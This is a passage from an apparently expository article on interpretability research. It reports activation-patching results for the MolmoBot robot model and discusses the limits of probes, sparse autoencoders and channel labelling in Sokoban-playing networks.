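Here τ₀ is the original path, τ_patch the path after the intervention, and τ_ref the path to the other object. E is 0 if the patch has no effect in the direction of τ_ref and 1 if it moves the path all the way there. The model MolmoBot has 36 connections between the part that processes images and text and the part that produces movements. Patching one of them, at layer 24, gave an E of over 0.5.

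The researchers then trained a version with only the three connections around that layer. It succeeded in 46.7% of 3,000 trials, compared with 46.9% for the original. Adapting the original to use layer 24 alone gave 44.5%, while the same adaptation with layer 12 gave 17.8%. This confirms that patching found a useful place, but it doesn't prove that the original didn't use the other 33 connections, because a retrained model can learn to send everything through whatever connections remain. The patches also covered only the first moment of each task, when the arm starts to reach, not the later grasp or release.

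### Labels, labour and gaps

A probe can find only concepts that the analyst has chosen to label. Bush and colleagues needed a good guess about what a Sokoban plan might look like, and they had to train new probes for every checkpoint because the labels depend on the agent's future behavior. Sparse autoencoders are networks that instead re-express activations as a small number of active features from a large set, and the analyst decides afterwards what each feature means. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) uses them to explain why robots fail at a task, and holds a feature at a fixed value while the robot runs to check that the feature affects the policy's actions.

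Labelling by hand also has to be repeated for each network. For four more Sokoban networks, Taufeeque and colleagues used an automatic method instead of inspecting by eye, and found similar channels and kernels. On the network they had already labelled by hand, the method identified box and agent channels with an F1 of 73.7%.

Their detailed account leaves much of the network's activity unexplained. They used a linear formula to predict each channel's activations from the objects on the board and the agent's future moves. The correlation between predicted and actual activations was 66.4% for box channels and 48.0% for channels that mix directions; the latter is not far above the 40.2% for unlabeled channels. They regard these figures as lower bounds because a linear formula can't account for routes that the network evaluates but does not choose. They also cannot yet explain how the agent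 decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving the agent one square sometimes changes which plan it chooses.
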